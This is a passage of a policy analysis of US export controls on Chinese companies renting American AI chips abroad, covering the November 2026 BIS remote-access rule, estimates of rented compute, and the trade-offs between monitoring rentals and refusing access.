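BIS exempts compute that a data center provides only for a "commercial recommender system", such as one that an online shop or social media company uses to decide which products or videos to show each user. BIS considers this use less of a threat to national security. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content. A system that generates new content doesn't qualify. Anyone relying on the exception must file a report with BIS.

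The exception could cover a large share of Chinese renting. ChinaTalk reports that DayOne, which runs the two largest data center sites ChinaTalk tracks in Johor, gets 69 percent of its revenue from one company with a leading short-form video platform. ChinaTalk thinks that company is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Recommending videos is central to ByteDance's business, but it also develops large language models and could use many of the same chips for both. ChinaTalk also quotes Chris McGuire, an export control analyst, who warned in a podcast that a broad reading of the exception would create a huge loophole.

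The exception is hard to enforce because an operator can't easily verify what a model is for. A customer could run a real recommender system by day and train a language model on the same chips at night. BIS would need continuous technical measurements to catch this, but the filing is only a statement by a company that wants the exemption.

### Why chips in the United States fall outside the rule

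The rule does not cover a Chinese company that rents 5,000 H100s in Virginia, because nobody exports those chips or transfers them within a foreign country. The rule's due-diligence note refers to a "foreign data center" for the same reason.

ChinaTalk expects BIS to "clarify" this, but a clarification is unlikely to extend the rule to rentals in Virginia, because the limit comes from the definition of a transfer and not only from the wording of one note. BIS could instead use its narrower power over activities by U.S. persons, but it would probably need something like the House bill to license ordinary commercial rentals in Virginia on a firm legal basis.

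The rule gives Chinese companies a reason to rent AI chips in the United States, where providers don't need the license that a Malaysian provider would. ChinaTalk raises the possibility that they will begin to rent "en masse" in Virginia. Proponents of domestic monitoring would welcome this shift, but no rule requires American providers to report such rentals.

### Whether BIS needed a new law

WilmerHale thinks BIS may have exceeded its authority by regulating a service, especially when one foreign company provides it to another. BIS's 2009 opinion and its support for the Remote Access Security Act both suggest that BIS used to think it lacked this power. The law firm Wiley makes a more modest criticism in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), saying that the rule considerably narrows the old position but does not entirely overturn it.

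In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls". The best argument for this is that BIS is still regulating items. Export law has long made permission to ship an item depend on what the recipient will do with it. For example, an exporter that knows a buyer makes missiles may need a license to ship it an ordinary machine tool. On this view, BIS does not regulate the rental itself and only sets conditions on what people may do with chips that are subject to American law.

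This argument is strongest for new shipments, where a chip crosses a border and the seller knows what it is for. It is weaker when an operator rents chips it already has to a new Chinese customer, because no chip is shipped and the operator can say that the end use is still renting out computing power. It is weakest for rentals that began before the rule existed, since their use hasn't changed.

An operator would also struggle to challenge the rule in court. Congress exempted most export control decisions from the usual judicial review of agency action, so the operator would have to argue that BIS had exceeded its authority under the statute or violated the Constitution. Even if a court struck down the parts that apply to operators, BIS could probably still require licenses for new chips. Data centers need new chips every few years, so BIS would keep much of its leverage.

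### BIS's claim about the 2023 rule

BIS also says that some of these rentals were already illegal. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from October of that year that expanded the original chip controls, requires a license to export advanced chips to most of the world "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a covered country. Most companies took this to cover sales to, say, the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now says that the requirement "is not, and has never been limited" to such sales, and that it also covers chips for a data center where a Chinese company is the main remote user, with more than half of the total compute.

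The two tests can give different answers for the same data center:

| Foreign data center | Chips rented to one Chinese company | New rule: more than 12 million TPP? | BIS's reading of the 2023 rule: more than half? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 H100s | 400 (6.3 million TPP) | No | Yes |
| 2,000 H100s | 1,200 (19 million TPP) | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 H100s | 1,200 (19 million TPP) | Yes | No |
| 10,000 H100s | 700 (11.1 million TPP) | No | No |

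A small data center can therefore need a license under the old rule even though it is below the new threshold. If BIS is right, many chips in Southeast Asia may have arrived illegally. BIS tells companies that broke the rule to disclose the violation voluntarily.

Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable". The National Law Review more bluntly calls the position retroactive. It notes that the 2023 rule never expressly covered renting, and that companies built data centers in Southeast Asia on the understanding that it didn't. BIS's own guidance in May 2025 treated model training for Chinese companies as a red flag for weapons and military uses, which would have been odd if that training already required a license.

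BIS's reading has some basis, though. If an operator signs a five-year contract with one Chinese company and then buys 2,000 chips to fulfill it, it is natural to say the operator bought the chips for that company. The reading is much harder to defend if the Chinese customer signed up a year after the chips arrived, because the exporter could not have known about that customer when it shipped them.

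### What BIS learns from the rule

Although the rule restricts access, it also makes companies collect information that nobody had to collect before, and some of this reaches BIS.

| Part of the rule | Who supplies the information | What BIS can learn | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Foreign data centers, through their chip suppliers | Whether people from covered countries own or control customers | When it asks |
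| License applications | Suppliers and operators | Who wants the compute, where and how much | Before it decides |
| Recommender filings | Companies using the exception | Which arrangements rely on it | When they use it |
| Monthly hardware reports | Suppliers to US-headquartered companies in the five countries | The parties, their parents, the end users, the products and the quantities | The following month |
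| Voluntary disclosures | Companies that may have broken the 2023 rule | Past shipments and rentals | When they come forward |

Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a company shipping chips without a license must also tell the recipient that renting out computing power above the threshold to covered companies would require a license. The notice would make it harder for an operator to claim later that it didn't know about the rule, but it gives BIS no information when it is sent.

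BIS does not regularly learn from any of these sources how much compute a customer has used, or whether the customer was training a model. It can attach reporting conditions to a license, so it could approve a rental and require monthly figures for chip-hours. BIS could then use licensing to monitor the customers it approved, but it would learn much less about those it refused, and nothing from this system about those that never applied.

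The customer checks also depend on answers passed along a long chain of companies. BIS asks the supplier, the supplier asks the data center, and the data center asks its customer, which may have to ask its own clients. Each company would lose business by giving an answer that fails the check. BIS can penalize a supplier in California fairly easily, but its main leverage over an operator in Johor is the threat to cut off its chip supply. In the rule, BIS also warns countries that tolerate evasion that they could face import restrictions or tighter chip licensing.

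### Reactions in industry, Congress and China

Some companies changed their plans before the rule came out. ChinaTalk reported that Oracle had agreed to lease 100,000 chips to Tencent for five years, but canceled in early November after US officials raised concerns. On December 5, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reported that, by the research firm SemiAnalysis's count, customers or providers had delayed or canceled $12.58 billion in AI cloud business since the rule. The count doesn't separate out business for training large models or business that will resume once companies have licenses.

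Law firms have mostly complained about the rule's burden and vague definitions. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies use the comment period, which runs until January 19, 2027, to challenge the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centers. The rule is already binding while BIS reads the comments.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by a large majority before BIS acted, which showed broad support for restricting remote access. Holland & Knight describes growing scrutiny from both parties, and the House disclosure about ByteDance and Alibaba came out on the day the rule took effect. It is unclear whether the administration will enforce the rule. ChinaTalk reports that a week after BIS issued the rule, President Trump persuaded Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang, who had stepped down as its head during a scandal over chip diversion and espionage.

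SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train more of their models in China and to use foreign data centers for inference. The threshold is low enough to also cover large inference services, so this shift would help only if the developers kept each service small, obtained licenses or found operators willing to break the rule. ChinaTalk suggests that Xi Jinping might not mind losing the rented compute. The Chinese government has pressed its companies to buy Chinese chips, and those companies would have less reason to resist if they couldn't rent American ones.

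Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Trump has recently talked about restricting the data centers that US companies operate abroad, though it is unclear what policy might follow.

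## Whether the AI workloads of interest stay on domestic cloud

Journalists and analysts have found Chinese developers renting chips mostly in Southeast Asia, and monitoring only data centers in the United States would miss those rentals. Premise 4 requires the workloads of interest to stay on domestic cloud, but most of the workloads that Chinese developers run on rented chips are already abroad.

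### Where Chinese companies rent

| Customer | Location | Operator | Reported size | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indonesia | An Indonesian data center | 2,300 Blackwell chips | About 5,200, if B200s |
| Tencent | Japan | A Japanese cloud provider | 15,000 B200s, for $1.2 billion | About 34,000 |
| ByteDance | Malaysia | Aolani Cloud | 36,000 B200s, planned | About 82,000 |
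| ByteDance | Malaysia | Oracle | Unknown | Unknown |
| Alibaba | Malaysia | Megaspeed | Unknown | Unknown |

INF Tech used its chips to train AI systems for finance and science. Tan thinks 2,300 chips are enough to adapt a leading model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That may overstate the gap, because at 40 percent utilization the chips could perform about 1.6 × 10^25 operations in 90 days and reach 10^26 in about a year and a half. However, the largest current models probably need much more.

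ByteDance rents on a larger scale. Aolani, a Southeast Asian cloud company, has leased it servers with H100s since February 2025, according to the technology site The Decoder, and the planned B200s would probably cost more than $2.5 billion. Oracle is an even more important supplier. In *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2025) say Oracle's relationship with ByteDance made Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, the second-largest AI hub in the world.

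Alibaba's arrangement is harder to trace. The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* describes documents showing that Alibaba accesses Megaspeed's chips through a Singapore shell company. A Cayman Islands company controls the shell, and Alibaba ultimately owns the Cayman company.

The largest known site is in Johor. *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that it holds 584,000 H100-equivalents, but Epoch doesn't know who owns the chips. ChinaTalk calculates that three Johor sites have about 94 percent of the overseas compute that Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. That figure probably exaggerates the concentration, because satellite images can reveal a huge new campus that serves one or two tenants but can't show whether a Chinese company has rented 5,000 of the 100,000 chips in an American data center.

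Tan says information about renting inside the United States is "much more limited". ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served companies headquartered in China, and none would disclose it. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 discussion of the Diffusion Rule, the analyst Dylan Patel called ByteDance a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other clouds, but those providers could be serving ByteDance from data centers in any country. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags* that Chinese companies can also legally build their own data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

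### How much compute they rent

The figure of 670,000 H100-equivalents that IAPS cites comes from King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an article on the site The Substrate. It is a lower bound, based on journalists' reports about particular deals. King's upper bound is 9 million, and she reached it by elimination:

1. Chip companies sold about 20 million H100-equivalents from 2022 through 2025.
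2. Without sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services, about 16 million remain.
3. Without the compute that cloud providers set aside for leading American AI developers, about 11 million remain.
4. After King sorted through a category of unidentified buyers, about 9 million were left for anyone to rent.

China would reach the upper bound only if it rented all of those chips. King thinks the true number is probably close to 670,000 if the reports are accurate. "US compute" in her title refers to American chips and cloud companies, wherever the machines are, so neither bound is an estimate of how much China rents inside the United States.

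ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, gives a median of 1,026,000 and a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It assigns a range of plausible sizes to each known project and adds a multiplier for undiscovered renting. It then repeatedly draws random values from these ranges and adds them up. The multiplier is a guess, so the result depends on judgment as well as evidence.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published another estimate in October. According to ServerNews' Russian article *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, the estimate was 1 million rented H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips* reports that the institute estimates about three-quarters of the rented compute is in Southeast Asia.

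| Estimate | Rented H100-equivalents | China's total, including rented | Rented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 1.03 million | 2.8 million | 37% |
| King, May 2026 | At least 670,000 | About 1.8 million, implied | About 38% |
| Institute for Progress, October 2026 | 1 million | 4.6 million | 24% by year-end |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | About 1.2 million | About 6 million, implied | About 20% |

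Estimates of rented compute are fairly close, but estimates of China's total differ by a factor of more than three, so the same amount of renting can look like a large or a small part of Chinese AI. King's "over 60 percent" compares the rented compute with what China owns, which makes it about 38 percent of the two combined. ChinaTalk's estimate of the rented share fell from more than a third to a fifth between April and November because it adopted a new model of China's total, even though its estimate of the rented amount went up.

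The agreement on about a million is also weaker evidence than it looks, since the analysts rely on many of the same news reports. The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to check the total independently, starting from the work that Chinese AI systems do. It calculates that this work needs at least 558,000 H100-equivalents and assumes that 20 percent of China's chips are in use at any time, which gives a total of 2.8 million. With 10 percent in use, the total would be 5.6 million, and with 30 percent it would be 1.9 million. The method also can't separate rented chips from owned ones.

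Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates a nearly identical number, about 660,000 H100-equivalents, for chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. No cloud provider's records would show those chips.

ChinaTalk's November estimate may be the most useful of these figures for monitoring. It puts rented chips at a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models. Rented chips tend to be in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones, so their share of the total understates their importance for large training runs.

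### Uncertainty as a reason to monitor

In April, ChinaTalk cited the wide range of its estimate as a reason to monitor cloud providers. It argued that without a credible number, the government can't tell how well its chip controls work or how far ahead the United States is. It called for KYC checks or something similar, even if the government doesn't restrict any rentals. King writes that if providers track how much they rent to Chinese companies, they don't publish the figures or, as far as she knows, give them to the government.

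The government seems to have had similar gaps. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that BIS's enforcement arm had begun to list the countries where Chinese companies use Nvidia chips remotely. Kimi K3, a strong model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, prompted the effort.

This is a good argument for collecting reports somewhere, but reports from American data centers would fill only part of the gap. If the Institute for Progress is right that three-quarters of the renting is in Southeast Asia, the rest of the world accounts for about 250,000 H100-equivalents, some of them in places like Japan. ChinaTalk therefore also calls for a way to make Nvidia tell the government who is using its chips at Southeast Asian cloud companies.

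A domestic count would still be worth having, because outsiders know least about compute renting in the United States. Finding almost none would also be useful, since it would show that the government needs to look elsewhere.

### Why Chinese companies rent in third countries

Tan writes that Chinese companies "most likely" prefer third countries because they know Washington can collect intelligence more easily inside the United States. Tan infers this without citing a statement from any Chinese company, and the known deals fit it only partly.

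Alibaba's use of shell companies suggests that it wants to hide where it rents computing power, although it may be more worried about American politicians than American spies. But ByteDance and Tencent both made deals with Oracle. The US government can demand an American provider's records from Malaysia as well as from Virginia, so a company that mainly feared American intelligence would have had good reason to avoid Oracle.

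More ordinary explanations include Malaysia's relatively cheap electricity and its submarine cables, which UA.News mentions. According to The Decoder, ByteDance also wanted Aolani's chips for customers and research outside China, where it earns about a quarter of its revenue. Southeast Asian operators have also been willing to reserve capacity for Chinese customers for five to seven years at a time.

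Jacobs, in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, reports a steady shift abroad since April 2025, when Washington restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. The timing shows that the restriction started the move. Chinese companies that needed the chips had to train abroad, while DeepSeek, which had stockpiled Nvidia chips, kept training at home. But the restriction doesn't explain why the companies went to Southeast Asia, because American law let them train in Virginia as well as in Johor.

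Why Chinese companies chose Malaysia over the United States matters for premise 4. If they avoid the United States because they fear surveillance, more monitoring will keep them away. If they went to Malaysia for cheap power and available buildings, they could come to the United States when conditions change.

### What could bring the work to the United States

The United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters as of May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). ChinaTalk reports that SemiAnalysis had expected China's largest cloud companies to lease nearly 4 gigawatts abroad by 2029. That is about 7 percent of the 56 gigawatts of data center capacity expected in the United States by the end of 2026. But Chinese customers would have to compete with American AI companies for space, and Carnegie warns that grid capacity, permitting rules and political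 opposition increasingly limit construction.

Price is unlikely to stop a developer that badly needs chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that a rack of B300s costing about $600,000 elsewhere sold for $2.8 million in China in October 2026. It also reports a proposal that Moonshot pay 30 to 50 percent more upfront than a non-Chinese customer would. Somewhat higher electricity prices in Virginia would hardly matter compared with such premiums.

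Nvidia may have given Chinese companies another reason to consider using American data centers. According to Tom's Hardware, it has told cloud partners worldwide that at least 51 percent of their services must go to non-Chinese companies, though Nvidia hasn't confirmed this. An operator with 10,000 chips could then rent 4,900 to Chinese companies only if it found other customers for 5,100. One Singapore-based company said non-Chinese customers were hard to find outside the United States. An American operator would have much less trouble finding them, so it could rent more chips to Chinese companies without breaking the limit.

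The government could also restrict how much compute American companies build abroad. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, would have done this with quotas. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) explains the limit for each country outside the group of close allies. From 2025 to 2027 it could import chips with a combined TPP of 790 million, or about 50,000 H100s, and up to twice that if it aligned its own controls with Washington's. Cloud companies that the US government had vetted could exceed the country limit, but the rule restricted where American ones put their total AI compute:

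- At least 50 percent had to be in the United States.
- At most 25 percent could be outside the United States and the 18 allied countries.
- At most 7 percent could be in any one country outside that group.

Under the AI Diffusion rule, an American company with a million H100-equivalents would have had to keep 500,000 in the United States and could have put no more than 70,000 in Malaysia. DayOne's Nusajaya site alone now has almost 12 times Malaysia's basic limit. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* expected the rule to hurt operators that had planned large sites in places like Johor. The quotas would have made chips scarcer in third countries, but Chinese customers could have rented in the United States, used Chinese chips or gone without.

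Restricting only foreign data centers creates a more direct incentive to rent in the United States. Tan argued in May 2026 that it would encourage Chinese companies to do so, and saw this as a reason to restrict renting abroad and in the United States together. The November 2026 rule does not cover American data centers.

### What could keep it away

Displacement can also work in the other direction, because some customers would choose Malaysia if American providers had to report their customers and Malaysian ones didn't. This was a serious objection to domestic monitoring before November 2026. It is weaker now, because a large Chinese customer in Malaysia needs its provider to get a license, and a company training a commercial model may choose to be reported rather than wait for a license that might never come.

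How much a company would have to reveal depends on the reporting threshold. At 40 percent utilization, a company could run about 8,000 H100s in Virginia for a year before reaching the 10^26 operations in Egan and Heim's scheme. The threshold for a license abroad is about 758 H100s. A company that moved 5,000 H100s' worth of work from Johor to domestic cloud in Virginia could therefore avoid the license requirement and not trigger a report to the government for well over a year.

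A Chinese military laboratory has more to lose from discovery than a commercial developer, and could use smuggled chips in China or rent small amounts of compute from several foreign operators. Monitoring domestic cloud might therefore cover large commercial training runs but miss the military computing that worries officials most.

The fear of a sudden cut-off is also stronger in the United States, where officials could stop a rental without another government's help and Congress could still pass the Remote Access Security Act. A developer might accept that risk for a 90-day training run but not for a five-year lease. So far, the fear of new rules has made Chinese companies want more foreign capacity. Khaleej Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) described them trying in early November to reserve it before Washington could act, with the smaller developers looking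 mainly at Southeast Asia.

Chinese data rules generally discourage companies from renting compute abroad. Since March 2024, a company has generally needed a government security assessment before it sends non-sensitive personal information about more than a million people out of China in a year, and the limit for sensitive information is much lower. Training on public text is easier to move abroad than training on the records of Chinese customers. A monitoring system in a Virginia data center would therefore be more likely to detect the early, most compute-intensive stage of training than the later work of adapting a model to Chinese users.

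Distance is a smaller obstacle, although ChinaTalk's April article expressed doubt that Chinese companies could use foreign chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data back and forth. Chips in a training cluster mostly exchange data with one another, and Jacobs reports that Alibaba and ByteDance already train their latest language models in Singapore and Malaysia.

Chinese-made chips could eventually draw the work home. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a site in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by ByteDance, with Huawei chips that supply about 123,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch projects that it will have 388,000 by the third quarter of 2027. These chips are an expensive substitute:

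| Site | Chips | Capital cost per H100-equivalent | Power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | Nvidia | About $31,000 | About 0.8 kilowatts |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab, China | Huawei | About $68,000 | About 1.8 kilowatts |

China's domestic AI chips are also in short supply. Tom's Hardware puts the supply at up to 3.5 million in 2026, including about a million made overseas, and demand at well over 5 million. While this shortage lasts, Chinese developers have a strong reason to rent American chips wherever they can, even under monitoring.

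### Movement since November 2026

There is no public evidence so far that Chinese companies have moved large workloads to the United States. The clearest recent attempt to move, before the rule, was to Europe. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, Moonshot was negotiating for at least 8,000 chips there to run its models and had asked about training. The rule now covers European data centers too.

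Since the rule took effect, reports have described work leaving Southeast Asia but not where it went. Nanos and colleagues write that operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks have paused loans for related projects. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports spare computing capacity in the region, while DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei chips.

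Chinese developers don't seem to have found an easy replacement for the overseas computing that the US has restricted. A source cited in Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* said the restrictions could delay the next model from the Chinese developer Zhipu until the first quarter of 2027 or later. If Zhipu could rent the same chips in the United States, it should not have to wait that long. American providers may be turning Chinese customers away even though the law allows the business, as Oracle did when it dropped its Southeast Asian lease with Tencent.

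But the rule had been in force for only 16 days by December 5, and existing foreign rentals can continue without a license until February 17, 2027. Companies may also be moving work to American data centers without outsiders noticing.

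## Monitoring and restriction compared

Premise 5 concerns whether what a government gains from monitoring, including the power to end a rental, outweighs the capability the customer gets. That depends on the alternative to renting. Renting out compute under supervision gives a government more control than selling chips does, but its advantage over refusing access is much less clear. Some of the disagreement about cloud policy comes from people comparing rental with different alternatives.

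### Selling, renting and refusing

Heim and Egan compared chips with cloud compute in their December 2023 comment to the Commerce Department, looking at four kinds of control:

| Kind of control | Sold chips | Rented compute |
|---|---|---|
| Which countries get access | Yes for the first destination, but not for later resale | Yes, if providers check their customers well enough |
| Who the users are | Limited to the first sale | Possible throughout the rental, with KYC checks |
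| What users do with the compute | None | Possible, because the amount of compute indicates the scale and potential risk of a project |
| Changes over time | None | High, because the provider can restrict or stop access at any stage |

Much of the right-hand column describes what providers could do. No rule in December 2026 makes domestic providers carry out the checks it assumes.

Controls on chips have improved slightly since 2023. Tang and Tran of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, report in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) that Nvidia has software that can show which country some of its newest chips are in, although the software can't switch them off. According to the Federal Register, buyers of H200s in China must also screen remote users, and shipments of each product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers receive. Tang and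 Tran think these conditions will be hard to audit once the chips are in China.

Heim and Egan's table leaves out the option of refusing access. It also leaves out the capability that the customer gains and the money involved. Adding these makes renting look less attractive:

| | Selling chips | Renting with monitoring | Refusing access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over users | Mostly ends with the sale | Lasts as long as the rental | Keeps known users out, but has no hold on what they do elsewhere |
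| Knowledge of use | Whatever the buyer reports | The customer, its chip-hours and probably the type of job | Little beyond license applications |
| Ability to stop later | Future sales only | At any time, though the customer keeps its downloaded models | Nothing to stop, but the government can relent |
| Capability transferred | Several years of computing per chip | Computing for the length of the rental | None from this source |
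| Commercial effect | Revenue for the chipmaker | Revenue for the chipmaker and the cloud provider | Lost revenue, and an opening for foreign suppliers |

Renting out a chip transfers more capability the longer the contract lasts. Owning a chip that lasts four years provides about 16 times as much computing as renting it for 90 days, but a five-year lease provides at least as much as a purchase would. A government that wants renting to transfer less capability than selling therefore has to limit how much each customer rents, or for how long.

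Restricting access, like monitoring it, requires identifying customers. A provider that can't recognize a Chinese military laboratory can't report it or refuse it access. CSET (2024) pointed out in a comment to the Commerce Department that a ban would work only as well as providers' customer checks, because Chinese companies might hide their identity or location.

### "Rent, not sell"

RAND published its commentary in August 2025, days after President Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from selling H20 chips to China. Supporters of such sales argue that they earn money and keep China dependent on American technology. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) adds that withholding chips pushes China to develop its own. RAND's case for renting instead has seven premises:

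1. Once the United States has sold a chip, it loses control of it for good and doesn't know who uses it or why.
2. Renting gives Chinese customers the computing power they want, so it brings the United States most of the benefits of selling.
3. Renting earns more, because the cloud provider pays for the chip and the Chinese customer then pays the provider.
4. A cloud customer finds it harder than a chip owner to pass access on to someone unauthorized.
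5. KYC checks let providers look for ties to the Chinese military.
6. The provider can shut off access at any stage.
7. Each renewal is a chance to negotiate, whereas a buyer replaces its chips only every three or four years.

The first premise is the strongest. Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* argues that a chip is more like a generator than a utility company. A generator's maker has no say in what the owner powers with it, while a utility controls the supply and the price. The article recommends renting out computing power or exporting AI models and applications instead to gain lasting leverage.

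The rent is extra income only if the provider has chips to spare, because otherwise it could have rented the same ones to an American company. Selling chips also brings the government money directly. Tang and Tran note that H200s bound for China must pass through an American testing laboratory, where they incur a 25 percent tariff.

Rented access can also be easy to pass on. Shenzhen University rented H100s from Amazon through an intermediary, and Alibaba used a shell company in Singapore. The fourth premise therefore depends on checks that cover the customer's own customers.

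The argument about renewals holds only for short contracts. Tan describes leases of five to seven years in Southeast Asia, which come up for renewal less often than buyers replace their chips. Domestic providers could offer shorter terms, but that would give developers who want a secure supply a reason to go elsewhere.

RAND's proposal also assumes that the United States doesn't sell advanced AI chips to China. Since January 2026 it has been willing to consider selling H200s, and Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the policy would let Chinese buyers acquire just under a million of them. Measured by TPP, that is about as much compute as analysts think Chinese companies rent. Tang and Tran say demand for American cloud services could fall if H200s become much easier to get in China, because owning chips can be cheaper and leaves a company less exposed to policy changes. Companies that bought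 chips instead of renting would also avoid the monitoring. So far the Chinese government has limited the problem by approving imports selectively, reportedly on condition that companies also buy Chinese chips.

Neither selling chips nor renting them out is likely to create lasting dependence. Just Security points out that Anthropic, an American AI developer, moved most of its computing from Nvidia chips to other kinds. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) also rejects the idea that selling hardware will make customers loyal to American software. A company that rents Nvidia chips can also switch once Chinese chips are good enough and plentiful enough, so renting gives the US government leverage only until customers have a better alternative.

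### What a ban would cost, according to CSET

In January 2024, CSET advised against banning American cloud providers from serving Chinese companies. It thought that few Chinese companies were renting advanced chips from American providers, and that a ban would have three drawbacks.

One risk of banning cloud sales to China was that foreign providers would take over the business. BIS would have had to base any ban on its power over U.S. persons, which a foreign provider could escape by keeping Americans off its China sales team. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about two-thirds of the cloud market in early 2023, but others were growing. CSET gave the example of Yotta, an Indian company that had ordered 16,000 H100s and planned to order another 16,000.

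Another was that Chinese developers would turn to Chinese chips. More users would give the chips' designers more experience and help them build better software, and software is a large part of Nvidia's advantage.

The last was the loss of "strategically useful information on China's AI development efforts". CSET suggested that the government could instead require providers to report how much Chinese customers used restricted chips. Officials could use the reports to measure China's research progress and how widely its companies were adopting AI.

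The November 2026 remote-access rule has weakened the argument about foreign providers. The rule applies to American chips abroad, whoever operates them, so Yotta would need a license to rent more than the threshold amount to a Chinese company, just as an American provider in India would. Foreign companies can still take the business if they use Chinese chips, but Tan notes that China has a severe shortage of chips for export.

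The argument about visibility concerns information that the government mostly doesn't collect. American cloud providers had no duty to report Chinese customers in 2024 and still have none. Apart from whatever intelligence agencies gather, a ban would therefore take away the government's opportunity to collect this information, rather than an existing source of it. This loss would matter only if the government would otherwise have collected the information.

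CSET also doubted that Chinese military and security organizations would rent from foreign providers, because they would worry about spying and Chinese rules would usually forbid them to send sensitive data abroad. If so, a ban would do little to slow military projects, and monitoring would reveal little about them. However, Tan reports that at least 11 state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries, though "state-linked" can mean a public university as well as a weapons laboratory.

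CSET expected Chinese renting of compute abroad to grow if the gap between the chips available outside and inside China widened. It has grown to roughly a million H100-equivalents, so a ban would now deny China far more compute than it would have in 2024. If the United States was monitoring that compute, a ban would also hide more of China's use from it.

### The case for refusing access

Supporters of restriction argue that the chip controls are meant to limit what China can do with AI. Tan says that some military uses, such as autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions, need chips on site. But rented compute is enough to train frontier models, analyze intelligence and meet most commercial needs. A Chinese developer can train the same model on 10,000 H100s in Virginia as on 10,000 in Shanghai, then download it and give it to the Chinese army. Monitoring may tell American officials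 who trained the model, but it doesn't make the model less useful to the army.

According to the Carnegie Endowment, the amount of compute matters more than the type of chip, and the advantage compounds. A company with more chips can build better products, then spend the added revenue on research and more chips. Renting chips lets Chinese companies enter this cycle, and monitoring does not slow it.

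Renting also helps companies that compete with American AI developers. Tan describes the worry that Chinese developers will use American compute to match the leading American models sooner, perhaps at lower cost, and take customers from the companies that invested billions in those models. American cloud providers and American developers therefore have different interests. At $5 per chip-hour, a provider would earn $108 million by renting out 10,000 H100s for 90 days, but the resulting model could cost an American developer more than that in lost sales.

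Finally, Chinese companies that can rent the best chips have less need to buy slightly worse ones, which weakens chip licenses as a bargaining tool. Tan notes that the United States has bargained with export controls before. It kept its access to Chinese rare earth minerals partly by suspending an expansion of those controls.

One reply is that denying compute no longer achieves much. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that developers increasingly improve their models through better algorithms and design. It cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which built highly competitive models at much lower cost than its American rivals. But a developer with better algorithms can do even more with more chips, and the reported delay to Zhipu's next model after the November 2026 rule suggests that rented compute still matters. If Chatham House is right,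 monitoring would also be less useful, because governments could infer less from chip-hours about what a developer can build.

Another reply is that China would retaliate. In 2025 the United States extended export controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of Chinese companies. China responded to this and to American tariffs with sweeping restrictions on rare earth exports. Both sides then suspended their measures for a year. Tan notes that China makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, which American weapons manufacturers need.

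The case for refusal depends mostly on whether the customer can replace the compute. Suppose the government refuses a Chinese company access to 10,000 H100s in Virginia, and the company can get 7,000 elsewhere. Refusal reduces the company's compute by only 3,000 chips, and the government can't monitor the 7,000 it gets elsewhere. If the company can't replace any of them, refusal denies it all 10,000 and leaves nothing to monitor.

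### Cutting off a customer on day 60

Proponents of renting rely heavily on the power to stop it. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 10,000 H100s in Virginia for a 90-day training run, and the provider cuts it off on day 60 on government orders. At 40 percent utilization, the developer has already performed:

10,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (5.2 × 10^6) ≈ 2 × 10^25 operations

It has spent $72 million, and the cut-off denies it the last 10^25 operations, for which it would have paid another $36 million.

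A developer whose access is cut off probably keeps most of the training it paid for. Developers save copies of a model throughout training so that they can restart after a fault, and a developer that feared a cut-off would regularly download them. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about half an hour. The extra data needed to resume training makes the copy several times larger, but downloading it would still take only a few hours. Nobody can recall these copies once they have left the data center.

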